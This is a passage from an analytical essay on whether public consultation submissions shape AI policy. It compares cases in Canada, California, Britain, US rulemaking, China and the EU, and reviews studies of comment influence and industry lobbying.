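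Errors may also affect some respondents more than others. Sarcastic answers are harder to classify than plain ones, as are long answers that make several points. A single success rate can't show whether the pipeline classified these less accurately, or whether it worked as well in French as in English.

Even a pipeline that sorts every answer correctly can lose what people asked for. A model may file a detailed proposal for an independent AI auditor under "public trust", and a summary may then reduce it to a general wish for more trust. Human sorters also lose detail this way, but a person reading thousands of answers may notice an odd and interesting one and mention it to a colleague. If the ministry had published the subthemes with a few full answers under each, outsiders could have judged how much was lost.

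Canada's ministry wrote that respondents "strongly emphasized" attracting and keeping AI talent, but gave no number. It could easily have published totals as well, as researchers did for the OECD's call on risk thresholds. Canada received far more answers, but counting them takes little work once a machine has labelled them.

The ministry did release the answers themselves, an improvement on Canada's earlier practice, so BetaKit could do its own count.

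### BetaKit's count

BetaKit listed keywords for four themes in the government's summary and ran a program to search the answers for them.

| Theme | Share of entries with a keyword |
|---|---|
| Economic growth | 35% |
| Ethical harms | 32% |
| Environmental harms | 27% |
| Productivity | 21% |

Overall, 35.6% of entries mentioned economic benefits and 34.6% mentioned harms. BetaKit concluded that the public was divided, but these figures don't quite show that. If the overall figure for harms combines ethical harms (32%) and environmental harms (27%), at least 24% of entries must have mentioned both (32 + 27 − 34.6 = 24.4). By the same arithmetic, nearly every entry that mentioned productivity also mentioned growth. Entries with one kind of keyword apparently tended to have others, perhaps because long answers contain more words of every sort. BetaKit doesn't report how many entries mentioned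 both benefits and harms, so the two groups could largely be the same people.

Counting keywords is a crude way to measure opinion. BetaKit counted "privacy" as a sign of concern about harm, but someone who thinks privacy law holds companies back will use the word too. The government had also asked about investment, trust and safety, and people repeat the words of the question they are answering.

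The count is still useful because BetaKit explained its method and put numbers on concerns the ministry had left vague. The ministry made AI adoption the second theme of its summary and linked it to productivity, but productivity came last of the four themes in BetaKit's count, behind environmental harms.

### Did Canada's strategy follow the answers?

The government launched its strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026. AI Governance Tracker's *Engagements on Canada's next AI Strategy* lists eight priority areas from the consultation summary, including talent, adoption, public trust, skills and Canadian control of infrastructure. ISED's *Overview of Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* describes six areas that cover much the same ground. As with the UN's seven themes, this overlap was almost guaranteed, because the ministry had asked about most of these subjects in its questionnaire.

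The government may also have already known what it wanted. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* noted that the summary echoed much of what Prime Minister Mark Carney and his AI minister, Evan Solomon, had advocated before the consultation.

ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* puts "Protecting Canadians and Safeguarding Democracy" first among its six pillars, which fits BetaKit's finding that harms came up about as often as economic benefits. But the strategy's headline targets are economic. Xinhua's *Canada unveils national AI strategy* (2026) lists adding nearly 200 billion Canadian dollars to the economy, creating 250,000 jobs in five years, and raising AI adoption from about 12% to 60% by 2034. The government also promised "robust environmental standards" for computing centres.

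Reporters found the strategy short on detail overall, and Ha (2026) singled out safety in *PM Carney government's AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details*. Industry was happier. The technology trade association TECHNATION saw "significant alignment" between its members' requests and the strategy, and supported the adoption target. The strategy's first pillar addresses concerns about harm, while the adoption target gives businesses a commitment that officials can be held to.

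Protection may also have come first because of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Before Solomon published the strategy, it emerged that OpenAI had earlier flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account, and he met the company to press for more safety measures. After those events, a minister would probably have put safety at the top whatever people had written in October.

Besides the online answers, the ministry had reports from an expert task force and nearly 300 longer policy submissions from businesses, public bodies and civil society groups. Human rights groups complained in an open letter that the consultation was too short and that the task force leaned towards industry. BetaKit's *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* reports that several signatories later organised a rival "People's Consultation on AI". A request that appears in both the strategy and the online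 answers may have reached the strategy through the task force.

### A list of changes in California

California gave a much clearer account of what it did with comments. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked three experts from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, for a report on governing generative AI. Their working group put a full draft online in March 2025 with a feedback form, received more than 60 submissions and published the final version in June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) summarises the objections and lists the changes to each section. The table pairs some of the objections with changes.

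| What respondents wrote | What the final report did |
|---|---|
| Transparency should have a purpose and lead to accountability | Stressed that transparency works best when it is "purposeful, actionable, and outcome focused" |
| The discussion of whistleblowers needed developing | Added protections for people who are not employees |
| Terms such as "adverse event" lacked precise definitions | Put more emphasis on starting with a narrow definition |
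| Thresholds based on computing power are useful, or deserve a firmer rejection | Strengthened its criticism of relying on computing power alone |
| AI companies cooperate more than tobacco and oil companies did | Said more about positive incentives, but kept its historical comparisons |
| The report should consider workers and jobs | Left the subject outside its scope |

The first row is about as close as a published record comes to showing influence. Respondents wanted disclosure to have a purpose, and the writers list that point among their changes. The row on computing power is weaker evidence, because respondents disagreed with each other and the writers moved further in the direction their draft already leaned.

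Even here, it isn't certain what caused the revisions. Bommasani and colleagues attribute them to "further review, feedback, and the rapid pace of change in the field" without saying which of these led to which change. Some of the new material clearly reflects later events, since they cite Anthropic's documentation for a model released in May 2025, after the draft. They also had advice from other experts, and they name 24 who reviewed the draft. Because they promised not to attribute feedback to individuals, readers can't tell whether a suggestion they adopted came from a company or a campaign group.

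The changes were also modest. Most add discussion or shift emphasis, and the working group says it disagrees with many of the criticisms it summarises. The report was only advice to a governor, and the group took no position on any bill. Adding a paragraph on whistleblowers to such a document is much easier than adding one to a law that companies must obey.

A few people were involved in both the California and Washington consultations. Bommasani, whose comment the American agency had cited on marginal risk, was a lead writer of the California report. Some respondents in California recommended the agency's report as a starting point on open models. A comment may therefore affect a later text by another government, and comparing a single draft with its final version would miss that effect.

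### The reversal in Britain

In December 2024 the British government opened a consultation on copyright and AI, in which it favoured letting developers train models on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. More than 11,500 responses arrived by the end of February 2025. By the government's count, 88% of those who used the online form wanted developers to need a licence in every case, and only 3% supported the government's option. Ministers later dropped that option as their preferred one without choosing a replacement.

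Submissions were only part of the pressure on ministers. Musicians, authors and newspapers campaigned publicly while the consultation was open. In 2025 the House of Lords repeatedly voted to add transparency duties for AI companies to a data bill. The government overturned those amendments, but agreed to publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI. The public campaign and the defeats in Parliament gave ministers reason to retreat even without the submissions.

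The effects of the campaign and the consultation are also hard to separate, because campaigners urged people to respond. The consultation gave campaigners an official proposal to attack and, afterwards, an official figure of 3% to quote. The consultation probably helped, but nobody can say how much.

A single submission almost certainly made no difference, since the result would have looked the same with a thousand fewer. In a consultation like this, respondents have influence collectively, as voters do. In California, by contrast, one respondent who pointed out a missing definition could matter alone, because the writers needed to hear the point only once.

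### Comparing the six cases

Four conditions might explain why comments had more effect in some cases than in others. Officials need a draft or proposal they can still change. They can use the answers more easily if they asked a specific question, and organised opposition makes the answers harder to ignore. If officials publish a reply, outsiders can see the result.

| Case | Draft still open? | Specific question? | Organised opposition? | Published reply? | What changed |
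|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | On paper, but for six days after closing | Partly, about a draft roadmap | None reported | General statement only | Nothing visible |
| Australia | Discussion paper, no draft | Broad | None reported | Yes, naming submissions | Temporary expert group |
| United States | No draft | 52 detailed sub-questions | No, most comments supported open models | Citations in endnotes | Concepts and evidence in the report |
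| Canada | No draft | 26 questions, many of them broad | Yes, mainly to the process | Summary without counts, plus the data | Unclear |
| California | Yes, for three months | Yes, about a full draft | None reported, views were mixed | Yes, changes listed by section | Emphasis and added discussion |
| Britain | Yes, a preferred option | Yes, a choice between options | Yes, very strong | Yes, with counts | The government's preferred option |

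The two clearest changes, in California and Britain, both came after officials had published specific proposals they could still change. This makes sense, since people can object more easily to specific wording than to a general topic. Colombia also had a draft, but hardly any time to change it. California made small changes without organised opposition, so it isn't necessary for those. It may be necessary for large changes, but Britain is the only example of one here.

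Unlike the other conditions, a published reply comes after the decision, so it mainly shows what influence the comments had. Officials who know they will have to explain their changes may also read the comments more carefully, but these cases don't show whether that happened.

Six cases are too few to separate the effects of the four conditions, because four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways and these governments also differ in size, legal system and what they were deciding. The cases show that comments sometimes enter official reasoning, but not how often they matter. They also show that governments can explain their changes with reasonable effort, as California did in a few pages.

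The choice of cases also biases the evidence. Aaronson and Moreno picked their three countries partly because those governments had published the comments. This leaves out governments that publish nothing, which may well be less willing to listen. This section includes Britain and California because something changed there, so two successes out of six cannot be taken as a success rate.

Other biases make comments look less influential than they are. An official who corrects an error after reading a comment may never record having done so, and researchers seldom write about consultations that led only to minor changes, such as clearer wording on a form.

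## Statistical and text studies: do final texts follow the comments?

Researchers estimate how often comments matter by comparing thousands of submissions with the texts that followed. Most of this work covers American regulations on subjects like air pollution and company law, because US agencies publish their proposals, the comments and the final rules. Fewer studies look at AI policy, and those studies are weaker.

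### How researchers turn letters into a success rate

Researchers start by breaking each submission into separate requests, because one letter may ask for a later deadline, a narrower definition and an exemption, and officials may grant only one of these. Language models now do much of this work. *Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, 2026) used one to label the topics in 4,322 submissions about the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law. The model produced 15,368 labels, between three and four per submission, and attached word-for-word quotes so that readers can check each label. It also found concerns that weren't on the researchers' list of topics, such as censorship by payment companies. However, a topic label doesn't show what a submission requests, since "age verification" covers arguments both for and against it.

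Next, the researchers sort the respondents into groups, which can be hard. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) studied comments to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The government's bulk files leave out the names of organisations, so the researchers had to guess from each comment's title whether it came from one. One set of rules labelled 28.6% of the comments as coming from organisations, and a stricter set labelled 14.4%. Any finding about whether organisations do better than individuals depends on that guess.

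The third step is to compare the draft with the final text, ideally clause by clause. Fan and Yao treat each duty in a rule separately and record whether the agency kept it, reworded it, changed its substance or dropped it. Text-similarity software is a poor guide to these changes, because replacing "30 days" with "90 days" alters little text but may completely change what a company has to do. When Fan and Yao checked their own software by hand, they found that it couldn't reliably distinguish rewording from changes in substance.

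Finally, the researchers estimate whether officials grant some groups' requests more often than others', usually controlling for factors such as comment length. The result is a match rate. Measuring influence also requires knowing what the organiser would have done without the comments.

Suppose an organiser receives 40 requests and 16 of them appear in the final text, a match rate of 40%. If the organiser's internal draft from the week before the call opened already contained 12 of those 16, only the other four can have been added because of the submissions.

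upper limit on influence = (16 − 12) ÷ 40 = 10%

The true figure may be lower than 10%, because a minister or another government could have asked for the same four things. It could be higher only if the submissions stopped officials from cutting some of the 12 that were already in the draft, an effect this calculation doesn't count.

The same correction can change who seems to have won. In the next table, the 40 requests come from two groups.

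| | Firms | Charities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| In the final text | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Already in the internal draft | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Added after the call | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Firms and charities each got two additions, although firms have a match rate of 60% and charities one of 20%. The rates differ because firms asked for more things that officials already wanted, so they don't show that firms were three times as influential. If we count only the requests that were not yet in the draft, firms got 2 of 10 and charities 2 of 18. Firms still look somewhat more successful on this measure, but two successful requests per group are too few to support much of a conclusion.

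Researchers almost never have the internal draft. In US rulemaking, they can compare the published proposal with the final rule, so they can at least see whether the text changed in the way a commenter asked. Officials may still have planned the change, or agreed with it, before anyone commented. This is the main alternative explanation for the results below.

### Who gets what they ask for in US rulemaking

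Early studies of US rulemaking found little evidence that commenting gave business undue influence, but later studies with more data found that it did. The best known of these is *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee. According to Fan and Yao's summary, it found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules and other commenters did not. Tran and colleagues, who reviewed a wider set of papers by Susan Yackee and others, report that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that well-resourced commenters do best.

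These findings make it hard to believe that all commenters have an equal chance, but they are weaker evidence of what caused the changes. An agency whose leaders want lighter regulation will tend to move towards business whether or not businesses comment. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter for the general point that a rule can match a group's preferences even if the group hasn't captured the agency.

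The kind of request also matters. In *When Will They Listen?*, Shapiro looked at rules with a large economic impact and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. Requests to clarify the language succeeded more than half the time, and requests to change the substance significantly less often. The 42% is a match rate, so it includes an unknown share of changes that agencies would have made anyway. Clarifications are probably the easiest changes to credit to commenters, because an official who wrote an ambiguous sentence usually didn't notice the ambiguity and has no reason to keep it once someone points it out.

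Judge-Lord looked for cases in which officials had not raised a subject themselves, which gets around part of the problem. In *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking*, he reasons that if a draft doesn't mention environmental justice, but activists raise it and the final policy then addresses it, their pressure may have mattered. Activist pressure changed how some policies dealt with the issue but not others. In a random sample of 182 rulemakings that he coded by hand, tribal governments and community groups directly affected by pollution were among the organisations least likely to get the substantive changes they wanted.

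Mass campaigns, in which an organisation gets its supporters to send the same letter, also seem to do badly. *Lost in the Flood?*, a conference paper, covers more than 1,000 such campaigns in EPA rulemakings. According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?*, the researchers compared the requested changes with the actual ones on five points: who was regulated, which substances, what outcomes, by what date, and how the agency would monitor compliance. The two agreed on all five points for 19% of the comments and on none for 54%. The conference paper describes this as an association, not definitive evidence about direct influence. That caution is right, because some of the 19% would have got their way without writing, and a campaign that lost on all five points might have prevented something worse.

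A campaign may also influence people outside the agency, such as members of Congress. In the *Conclusion* to his project, Judge-Lord reports that large pressure campaigns tend to go together with involvement by members of Congress, and that coalitions with more members of Congress on their side win more often. The EPA's engineers may learn nothing from fifty thousand identical emails that still persuade a senator to call the agency. It is hard to be sure that campaigns cause this involvement, because a rule that is already in the news will attract both campaigners and senators. But the pattern resembles the British copyright consultation, where the political effect came from the number of responses rather than from any single one.

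### Why agencies cite comments they reject

A citation is not a reliable sign that a comment worked, though many people treat it as one. The best evidence for this comes from Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), which covers 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. According to Tran and colleagues, Love found that about two-thirds of the citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. The remaining third is again an upper limit on influence, because an agency can cite a comment in support of a change it had already decided to make.

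Agencies have a good reason to cite comments they reject, because a court may overturn a rule if the agency overrules a significant objection without describing it and explaining why. An agency can accept a helpful correction to a definition without naming anyone, since that carries no such risk. Love argues that agencies use citations to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide. He also finds that the comments they cite and reject come particularly from well-resourced groups, which are the most likely to be able to afford a lawsuit.

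Shapiro's results fit this explanation. Agencies replied in much more detail to comments about a rule's legal foundation than to other comments, but rarely changed the policy in response. Measuring influence by the length of the reply would therefore make these commenters seem the most influential.

### Agencies also revise what nobody comments on

To judge whether comments lead to revisions, we need to know how often agencies revise proposals without them. Fan and Yao come closest to providing that baseline. They took 36 EPA rulemakings from 2010 to 2022, with 70,075 readable comments, and used a language model to match comments to the duties they discussed. Their analysis covers 12,243 proposed duties from 29 of the rulemakings.

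The EPA revised 69.0% of the duties that at least five commenters had addressed, and 51.5% of the others. If it would have revised the heavily discussed duties at that lower rate anyway, the comments could account for the remaining 17.5 percentage points, or about a quarter of the revisions in that group.

Even a quarter may be too high, because controversial rules attract more comments and are probably also rewritten more for other reasons. When Fan and Yao compared duties within the same rulemaking, they could no longer establish a link. The odds of revision were an estimated 1.54 times as high for heavily discussed duties, but the plausible range was 0.83 to 2.87, which includes no effect. Most revisions in the study were to duties that no commenter had addressed.

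Whether comments supported or opposed a duty didn't clearly matter either. The agency revised 62.3% of the duties that drew at least one opponent and 68.3% of those that drew at least one supporter (some drew both), a difference that could easily be due to chance. If officials simply counted letters for and against, one would expect opposition to produce more revision than support.

The results for organisations are surprising given the research on business. Fan and Yao looked at 116 heavily discussed duties that the agency had either reworded or changed in substance. Organisations made up most of the commenters on 87% of the duties that were only reworded, and on 57% of those changed in substance. If organisations usually won on substance, they should have been the majority more often on the duties changed in substance. But the pattern comes from differences between rulemakings, not within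 them, and it depends on guesses about which commenters were organisations.

Fan and Yao conclude that the inequality arises before the agency responds, when people need resources to find the clause that affects them and contest it. This is plausible for a 200-page rule, but a gap in their data could affect the result. In the full set of EPA comments from which they drew their sample, 57% consisted only of an attached file, the format many organisations use. They recovered the text of 1,634 attachments for the sample. A duty may therefore appear undiscussed even though a trade association wrote four pages about it in a PDF, and one would most expect comments like that to change a rule.

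### Company letters to the securities regulator

*Comments that Count* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case that company letters change rules. It covers 25 corporate governance rules that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed and finalised between 2007 and 2023, and more than 6,600 letters. A language model classified whether each letter favoured managers, for example by asking for less oversight of their decisions. Over 96% of the letters from public companies favoured managers, compared with 28.7% of those from academics, 22.9% from institutional investors and 8.4% from individuals.

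For each material change to a rule, the researchers then found the letters the SEC cited when explaining it and checked whether the change went in the direction those commenters had asked for. This is a better measure than counting citations, because it separates letters the agency cited and followed from those it cited and rejected.

A company's letter received 69.4% more citations than an academic's. It was also followed by 0.354 more favourable changes, net of unfavourable ones, or about one more for every three letters. The SEC can cite several companies for the same change, so this doesn't mean that every third letter produced a separate change. The advantage remained when the researchers controlled for the letters' length and sophistication. They suggest that the SEC gives companies more weight partly because companies can sue. Courts threw out SEC rules in 2011, 2023 and 2024.

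Du and colleagues use share prices to address the objection that the SEC may propose stricter rules than it wants and then retreat as planned, so that companies seem to win without having any influence. If everyone expected the retreat, the final rule would not be news to investors. But over a three-day window around its release, shares of companies that the SEC had cited for a change favouring managers fell by 0.718% relative to the market, while shares of companies whose letters it had not cited in this way rose by 0.676%.

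The fall also supports Du and colleagues' argument that managers used the comment process to protect themselves at their shareholders' expense. Shareholders may therefore lose even when their company gets what it asked for in a consultation.

The share prices are good evidence that the SEC's retreat was not already expected. They are weaker evidence that the letters caused it, because investors would have been just as surprised if the SEC had retreated because of private meetings or a change of commissioners. Du and colleagues accept that a letter may be only the visible part of a company's wider strategy. Their measure also relies on the SEC to name the letters behind each change, and if the SEC fears a lawsuit, it has a reason to name the companies that could bring one.

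### Who wanted what from the US AI Action Plan

The largest set of American comments on AI policy comes from a White House request for information that ran from 6 February to 15 March 2025. President Trump's January executive order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI had called for an action plan within 180 days. The White House published 10,068 comments in April, and the plan followed in July with three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

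Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, analysed the comments before the plan came out. They read 45 submissions closely and used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to label every commenter with an institution type and up to two of six "worldviews", such as "accelerationist" (wants speed and deregulation) or "safety advocate" (worries most about catastrophic risks).

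Technology companies mostly wanted American leadership, national security and little regulation, and they favoured federal rules that would override state rules. Older suppliers of business software and hardware tended to present themselves as responsible developers, whereas the leading AI laboratories, internet platforms and venture capital firms tended to be accelerationist. Hardly any company argued mainly for safety, with Anthropic the notable exception. Civil society groups asked for protection from harm, respect for civil liberties and copyright, and investment in education and training.

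The classification is less precise than the size of the dataset suggests. When Carvão and colleagues compared Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, the two models agreed on about 99% of institution types but only about 85% of worldviews, and agreement doesn't show that either model was right. The instructions also specified how to label some hard cases, such as putting comments that stressed American leadership in the context of international competition under "national security hawk". A start-up asking for cheaper electricity to beat China might therefore have been labelled a hawk.

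The "civil society" category included individuals, universities and governments, but also every trade association and large companies outside the technology sector, such as JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo. Including business associations should make the two sides look more alike, so the gap between technology companies and everyone else is probably real. It is less clear how much of the gap reflects campaign groups and how much individuals.

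The researchers also told the model to discard comments without meaningful policy input, which removed 485, nearly 5%. One discarded comment said that AI "has no place in the future of America". That is an opinion about policy, even if it doesn't help anyone draft a plan, and dropping such comments makes the commenters look more willing to accept AI than they were. Carvão and colleagues call the comments a "representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI", but they aren't representative, because people chose whether to comment.

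Individuals probably sent most of the comments on the Action Plan. Tran and colleagues' 13,698 comments on 40 federal calls seem to include these, since they took comments from the site where the White House published them. If all 10,068 Action Plan comments are in that total, the other 39 calls account for at most 3,630. At least 8,327 of the total were short comments from individuals, so at least 4,697 of the Action Plan comments, or 47%, came from individuals. The real share is likely to be a good deal higher. The 16 companies that Carvão and colleagues call "Big Tech" sent 16 of the 10,068 submissions, or 0.16%.

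### Whose concerns the plan reflected

*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the comments with the finished plan. The researchers used topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and counted how often words appeared in comments from different groups, including academics, individuals and the private sector. Individuals wrote mostly about AI's impact on life, while the other groups wrote more about developing it. The researchers found that the plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policies and development, and reflected individuals' concerns less.

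We would expect this result if companies had influenced the plan, but also in other cases. The method measures whether a letter and the plan cover the same topics, not whether the plan does what the letter writer requested. If one person writes to request stricter export controls and another to request their abolition, a plan that mentions export controls matches both letters. Style is also a problem, because companies employ people to write in the same policy language that governments use in their plans. An illustrator who describes losing her commissions uses words that are unlikely to appear in a government plan, even if the government gives her everything she wanted.

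The rival explanation is especially strong here because the President had ordered the removal of barriers to American AI leadership before the call opened. A company that asked for leadership and light regulation was asking for what the government had already announced. In the invented example, such requests would be among the 12 already in the internal draft. Companies may have influenced the executive order, but not by answering a call that the White House issued afterwards.

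A better test would leave out everything in the January order. If companies asked for a specific measure that no official had mentioned before March, and the July plan contained it, that match would be worth investigating. Karakanta and colleagues' study shows that the plan has more in common with some letters than with others, but not that the plan would have been different if nobody had written.

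### China's rules on generative AI

The rival explanation fits China less well, because the first draft there went against what companies wanted. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on generative AI that would have made providers legally responsible for everything their systems produced. Experts called this unworkable, and some sent the regulator their criticisms. The final rules came out in July, 64 days after the call for comments closed. They covered only services open to the public, exempted research and development, and asked providers to take sufficient measures against forbidden content instead of guaranteeing that none would appear.

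*Public Consultation and Policy Change in China's Cyber Governance* (Brussee, 2026) examines whether this was typical. It measures how much the text changed between the public draft and the final version of the 25 CAC documents up to 2023 for which both existed. One of its two measures, Jaccard similarity, is the number of distinct words that the two versions share, divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. A lower score means more change. If a draft has 100 distinct words and the final version keeps 80 of them and adds 20 new ones, the similarity is 80 ÷ 120, or 0.67.

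Brussee judged that the regulator had strong views on some subjects, such as censorship, and weaker views on others, such as personal data and consumer protection. The median similarity was 0.78 for documents on the first group of subjects and 0.53 for documents on the second. Documents on new technologies changed no more than others. Documents on subjects likely to be controversial, taken together, also changed no more than others, although the regulator made larger changes on personal data, where the public's complaints are about companies rather than the state.

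Texts that more agencies had signed also tended to change more. The correlations were −0.25 and −0.38 on the two measures, and with 25 documents neither is quite strong enough to rule out chance. The link became much stronger once Brussee removed an outlier, a set of cybersecurity rules that 13 agencies had signed and that hardly changed. He reasonably attributes that exception to national security, but removing a case that doesn't fit from such a small sample always makes a pattern look clearer.

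The generative AI rules changed more than any other CAC document but one, and seven agencies signed the final version. Brussee argues that the Chinese government was divided between controlling what chatbots say and keeping up with the United States. Companies could plausibly argue that falling behind was also a threat to security. Officials have a reason to grant a request when the comment presents it in terms of their own goals.

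The regulator's first draft shows that the regulator initially disagreed with industry. But other parts of the government may have agreed with industry all along and used the two months to get their way. Brussee can't tell whether they or the comments changed the text, because the CAC doesn't publish the comments it receives and may go on negotiating in private while a call is open. He acknowledges that public comments may not explain every change. His study is best read as evidence about when a text is still open to change. Comments can only have influence during that time, but the study doesn't measure how much they have.

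### What got through to the EU AI Act

The European Commission consulted the public on AI in 2020, and the EU adopted a binding law, the AI Act, in 2024. In a master's thesis at Leiden University, *What Survives Legalisation?*, Lake (2026) compares the consultation submissions with the Act. Lake sorted the claims in the submissions by the kind of belief they expressed and grouped respondents who held similar combinations of beliefs. These groupings cut across industry, civil society and public authorities, so a company and a campaign group could be in the same group.

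Lake found that claims about regulatory design, oversight and administrative responsibility were more visible in the Act than broad ethical claims or arguments about Europe's strategy. His explanation is that lawmaking filters claims, because someone has to turn a claim into a duty that a regulator can check before it can go into a law. Drafters have less of this work to do when a respondent asks for companies to keep records of how a system was tested than when one asks for AI to serve humanity.

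This is a useful warning against blaming every gap between submissions and law on lobbying. But it is weak evidence that consultation affected the Act, because laws consist largely of duties and procedures. Even if the drafters had read none of the submissions, the Act would still contain more about oversight than about visions of society, so claims about oversight would still match it better.

The Commission's own views are another possible explanation. The white paper it was consulting on had already presented AI as a source of risk that needed regulation, so respondents who discussed how to regulate were working within the Commission's framing. Lake cites research by Jonas Tallberg and colleagues, who found that sharing policymakers' beliefs, alongside resources, plays a decisive role in influence in the EU. That finding is close to this explanation, since people who already agree with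 officials will often seem to have persuaded them. Four years of negotiation also separated the consultation from the adopted law. Lake doesn't claim to show cause, and calls filtering a plausible explanation.

Comparing the white paper, the submissions and the Commission's 2021 proposal would do more to separate these possibilities. If a duty was missing from the white paper but appeared in several submissions and then in the proposal, the consultation would be a likely source. Comparing submissions only with the 2024 Act credits the consultation with provisions that the Commission already had in mind in 2020 or that governments and the European Parliament added later.

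### What carries over to soft law

No court makes the UN or the OECD answer comments, so two of the American findings may not apply to them. The first concerns citations. American agencies often cite comments when making a rule to protect themselves in court, but an organiser with no duty to answer comments doesn't have that motive. The US telecommunications agency cited dozens of comments in its 2024 report on open AI models, which followed a request for information, so it could have cited none. The report's endnotes may therefore be better evidence of what officials used than the citations in a final rule, though the agency could still have chosen comments to support conclusions it had already reached.

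The second is the advantage companies get from being able to sue. If Du and colleagues are right that the threat of a lawsuit helps explain why the SEC favours companies, that part of the advantage should disappear in soft law. Governments can instead apply pressure by refusing to join a consensus, and companies by declining to follow a voluntary code. The groups most likely to lose influence in the move from binding rules to soft law are those that rely mainly on lawsuits, including some environmental and civil liberties groups as well as industry.

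Lake's filter may even work in reverse. Binding law favours claims that drafters can turn into precise duties, but states find precise duties hardest to agree on by consensus. At the UN's 2026 Dialogue, the co-chairs' list of common ground included general calls for cooperation but not red lines. A respondent who writes something close to a legal clause, as advice that works in Brussels suggests, could do worse in Geneva than one who sends a vague paragraph.

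Any estimate of how much comments changed a text has to subtract what officials would have done anyway, and that share is probably larger in soft law. For example, states had settled the Dialogue's themes and its second meeting before the call for submissions opened.

Soft law is also easier to change. Adding a phrase about children or the environment to a set of principles places little burden on a government, whereas a new duty in an EPA rule may cost an industry millions and be challenged in court. Match rates for soft law could therefore be higher than the American ones even if respondents have no more power over what governments do. Researchers who compare the two would need to record how much each granted request obliges anyone to do.

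## Interviews and investigations: influence outside the open call

Comparing submissions with final texts misses influence outside the consultation. Companies and campaigners also meet officials, sit on advisory groups, pay for research and lobby legislators, and little of this leaves a public record. To study it, researchers mostly have to interview insiders or obtain confidential documents.

### What insiders say matters

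In *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) report on 17 interviews about how companies influence American policy on general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a list of mechanisms and asked which mattered most at the time. The table lists the six that came up most often and two that came up less often.

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Example from the interviews |
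|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would help China win an AI race |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university labs and research centres |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Presenting company engineers as the people who really understand AI |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |
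| Donations and gifts | 4 | Backing candidates who oppose regulation |
| Information overload | 1 | Sending officials more than they can assess |

Public comments have no row because they weren't on the list, so their absence doesn't mean they ranked last. They came up only once as a channel for companies, when an expert mentioned the many industry comments on a risk framework from the US standards institute NIST as a possible case of information overload. Wei and colleagues define advocacy broadly enough to include comments, but the experts' examples were mostly social events and meetings. When experts brought up notice and comment, they supported it as a way to give individuals and civil society more access.

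Industry also seems to account for a much larger share of lobbying and private meetings with officials than of consultation submissions. According to a count that Wei and colleagues cite, industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. Firms and business associations sent only 12% of the submissions on open AI models the following year. In Brussels, one expert said, 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry, which had sent 29% of the responses to the Commission's 2020 white paper. Lobbyists, meetings and submissions can't be compared precisely, but the gap is large in both places.

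Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured US policy. Wei and colleagues use "capture" only when industry influence leads to a result against the public interest, so successful lobbying for a sensible rule would not count.

### Counting interference in news reports

A newer study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), covers more ground but depends on what journalists report. It sorts the industry's methods into 27 mechanisms. Four involve direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and private meetings, and three involve conflicts of interest, such as officials moving to companies they used to regulate. Four work through the market, six through avoiding or breaking the law, and ten through research and public debate. Like the earlier list, this one has no separate entry for answering a public consultation.

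The researchers then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection compiled by experts and took 75 from Reuters coverage surrounding three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. They found 249 instances, and only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none.

That total doesn't measure how much industry changed policy, which Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure. Many of the instances, such as hyping a product or breaking copyright law, don't involve asking an official for anything. The results also depend heavily on which articles were chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection but only 3% of those from Reuters. The Reuters figure is probably low because a news agency covering a summit seldom finds out about lobbying, though it could also mean that lobbying is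 rare.

The labels also involved a lot of judgement. Two people read each article separately, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion, but another pair of readers might well have reached a different total. The study is more useful as a list of mechanisms to look for than as a measure of how often they occur.

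### The EU's code of practice

The best case for comparing open and private channels is the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the EU drew up between 2024 and 2025. The code sets out how companies that develop general-purpose AI models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary. The Commission's AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, and these experts wrote the drafts. They included Yoshua Bengio and Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report.

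The process began in summer 2024 with an open consultation that drew 427 submissions. In its background paper, the AI Office (2024) promised that the answers would "form the basis" of the first draft. Nearly 1,000 people then attended an online plenary on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Participants had to sign up by 25 August, and only they and official observers could comment on the later drafts.

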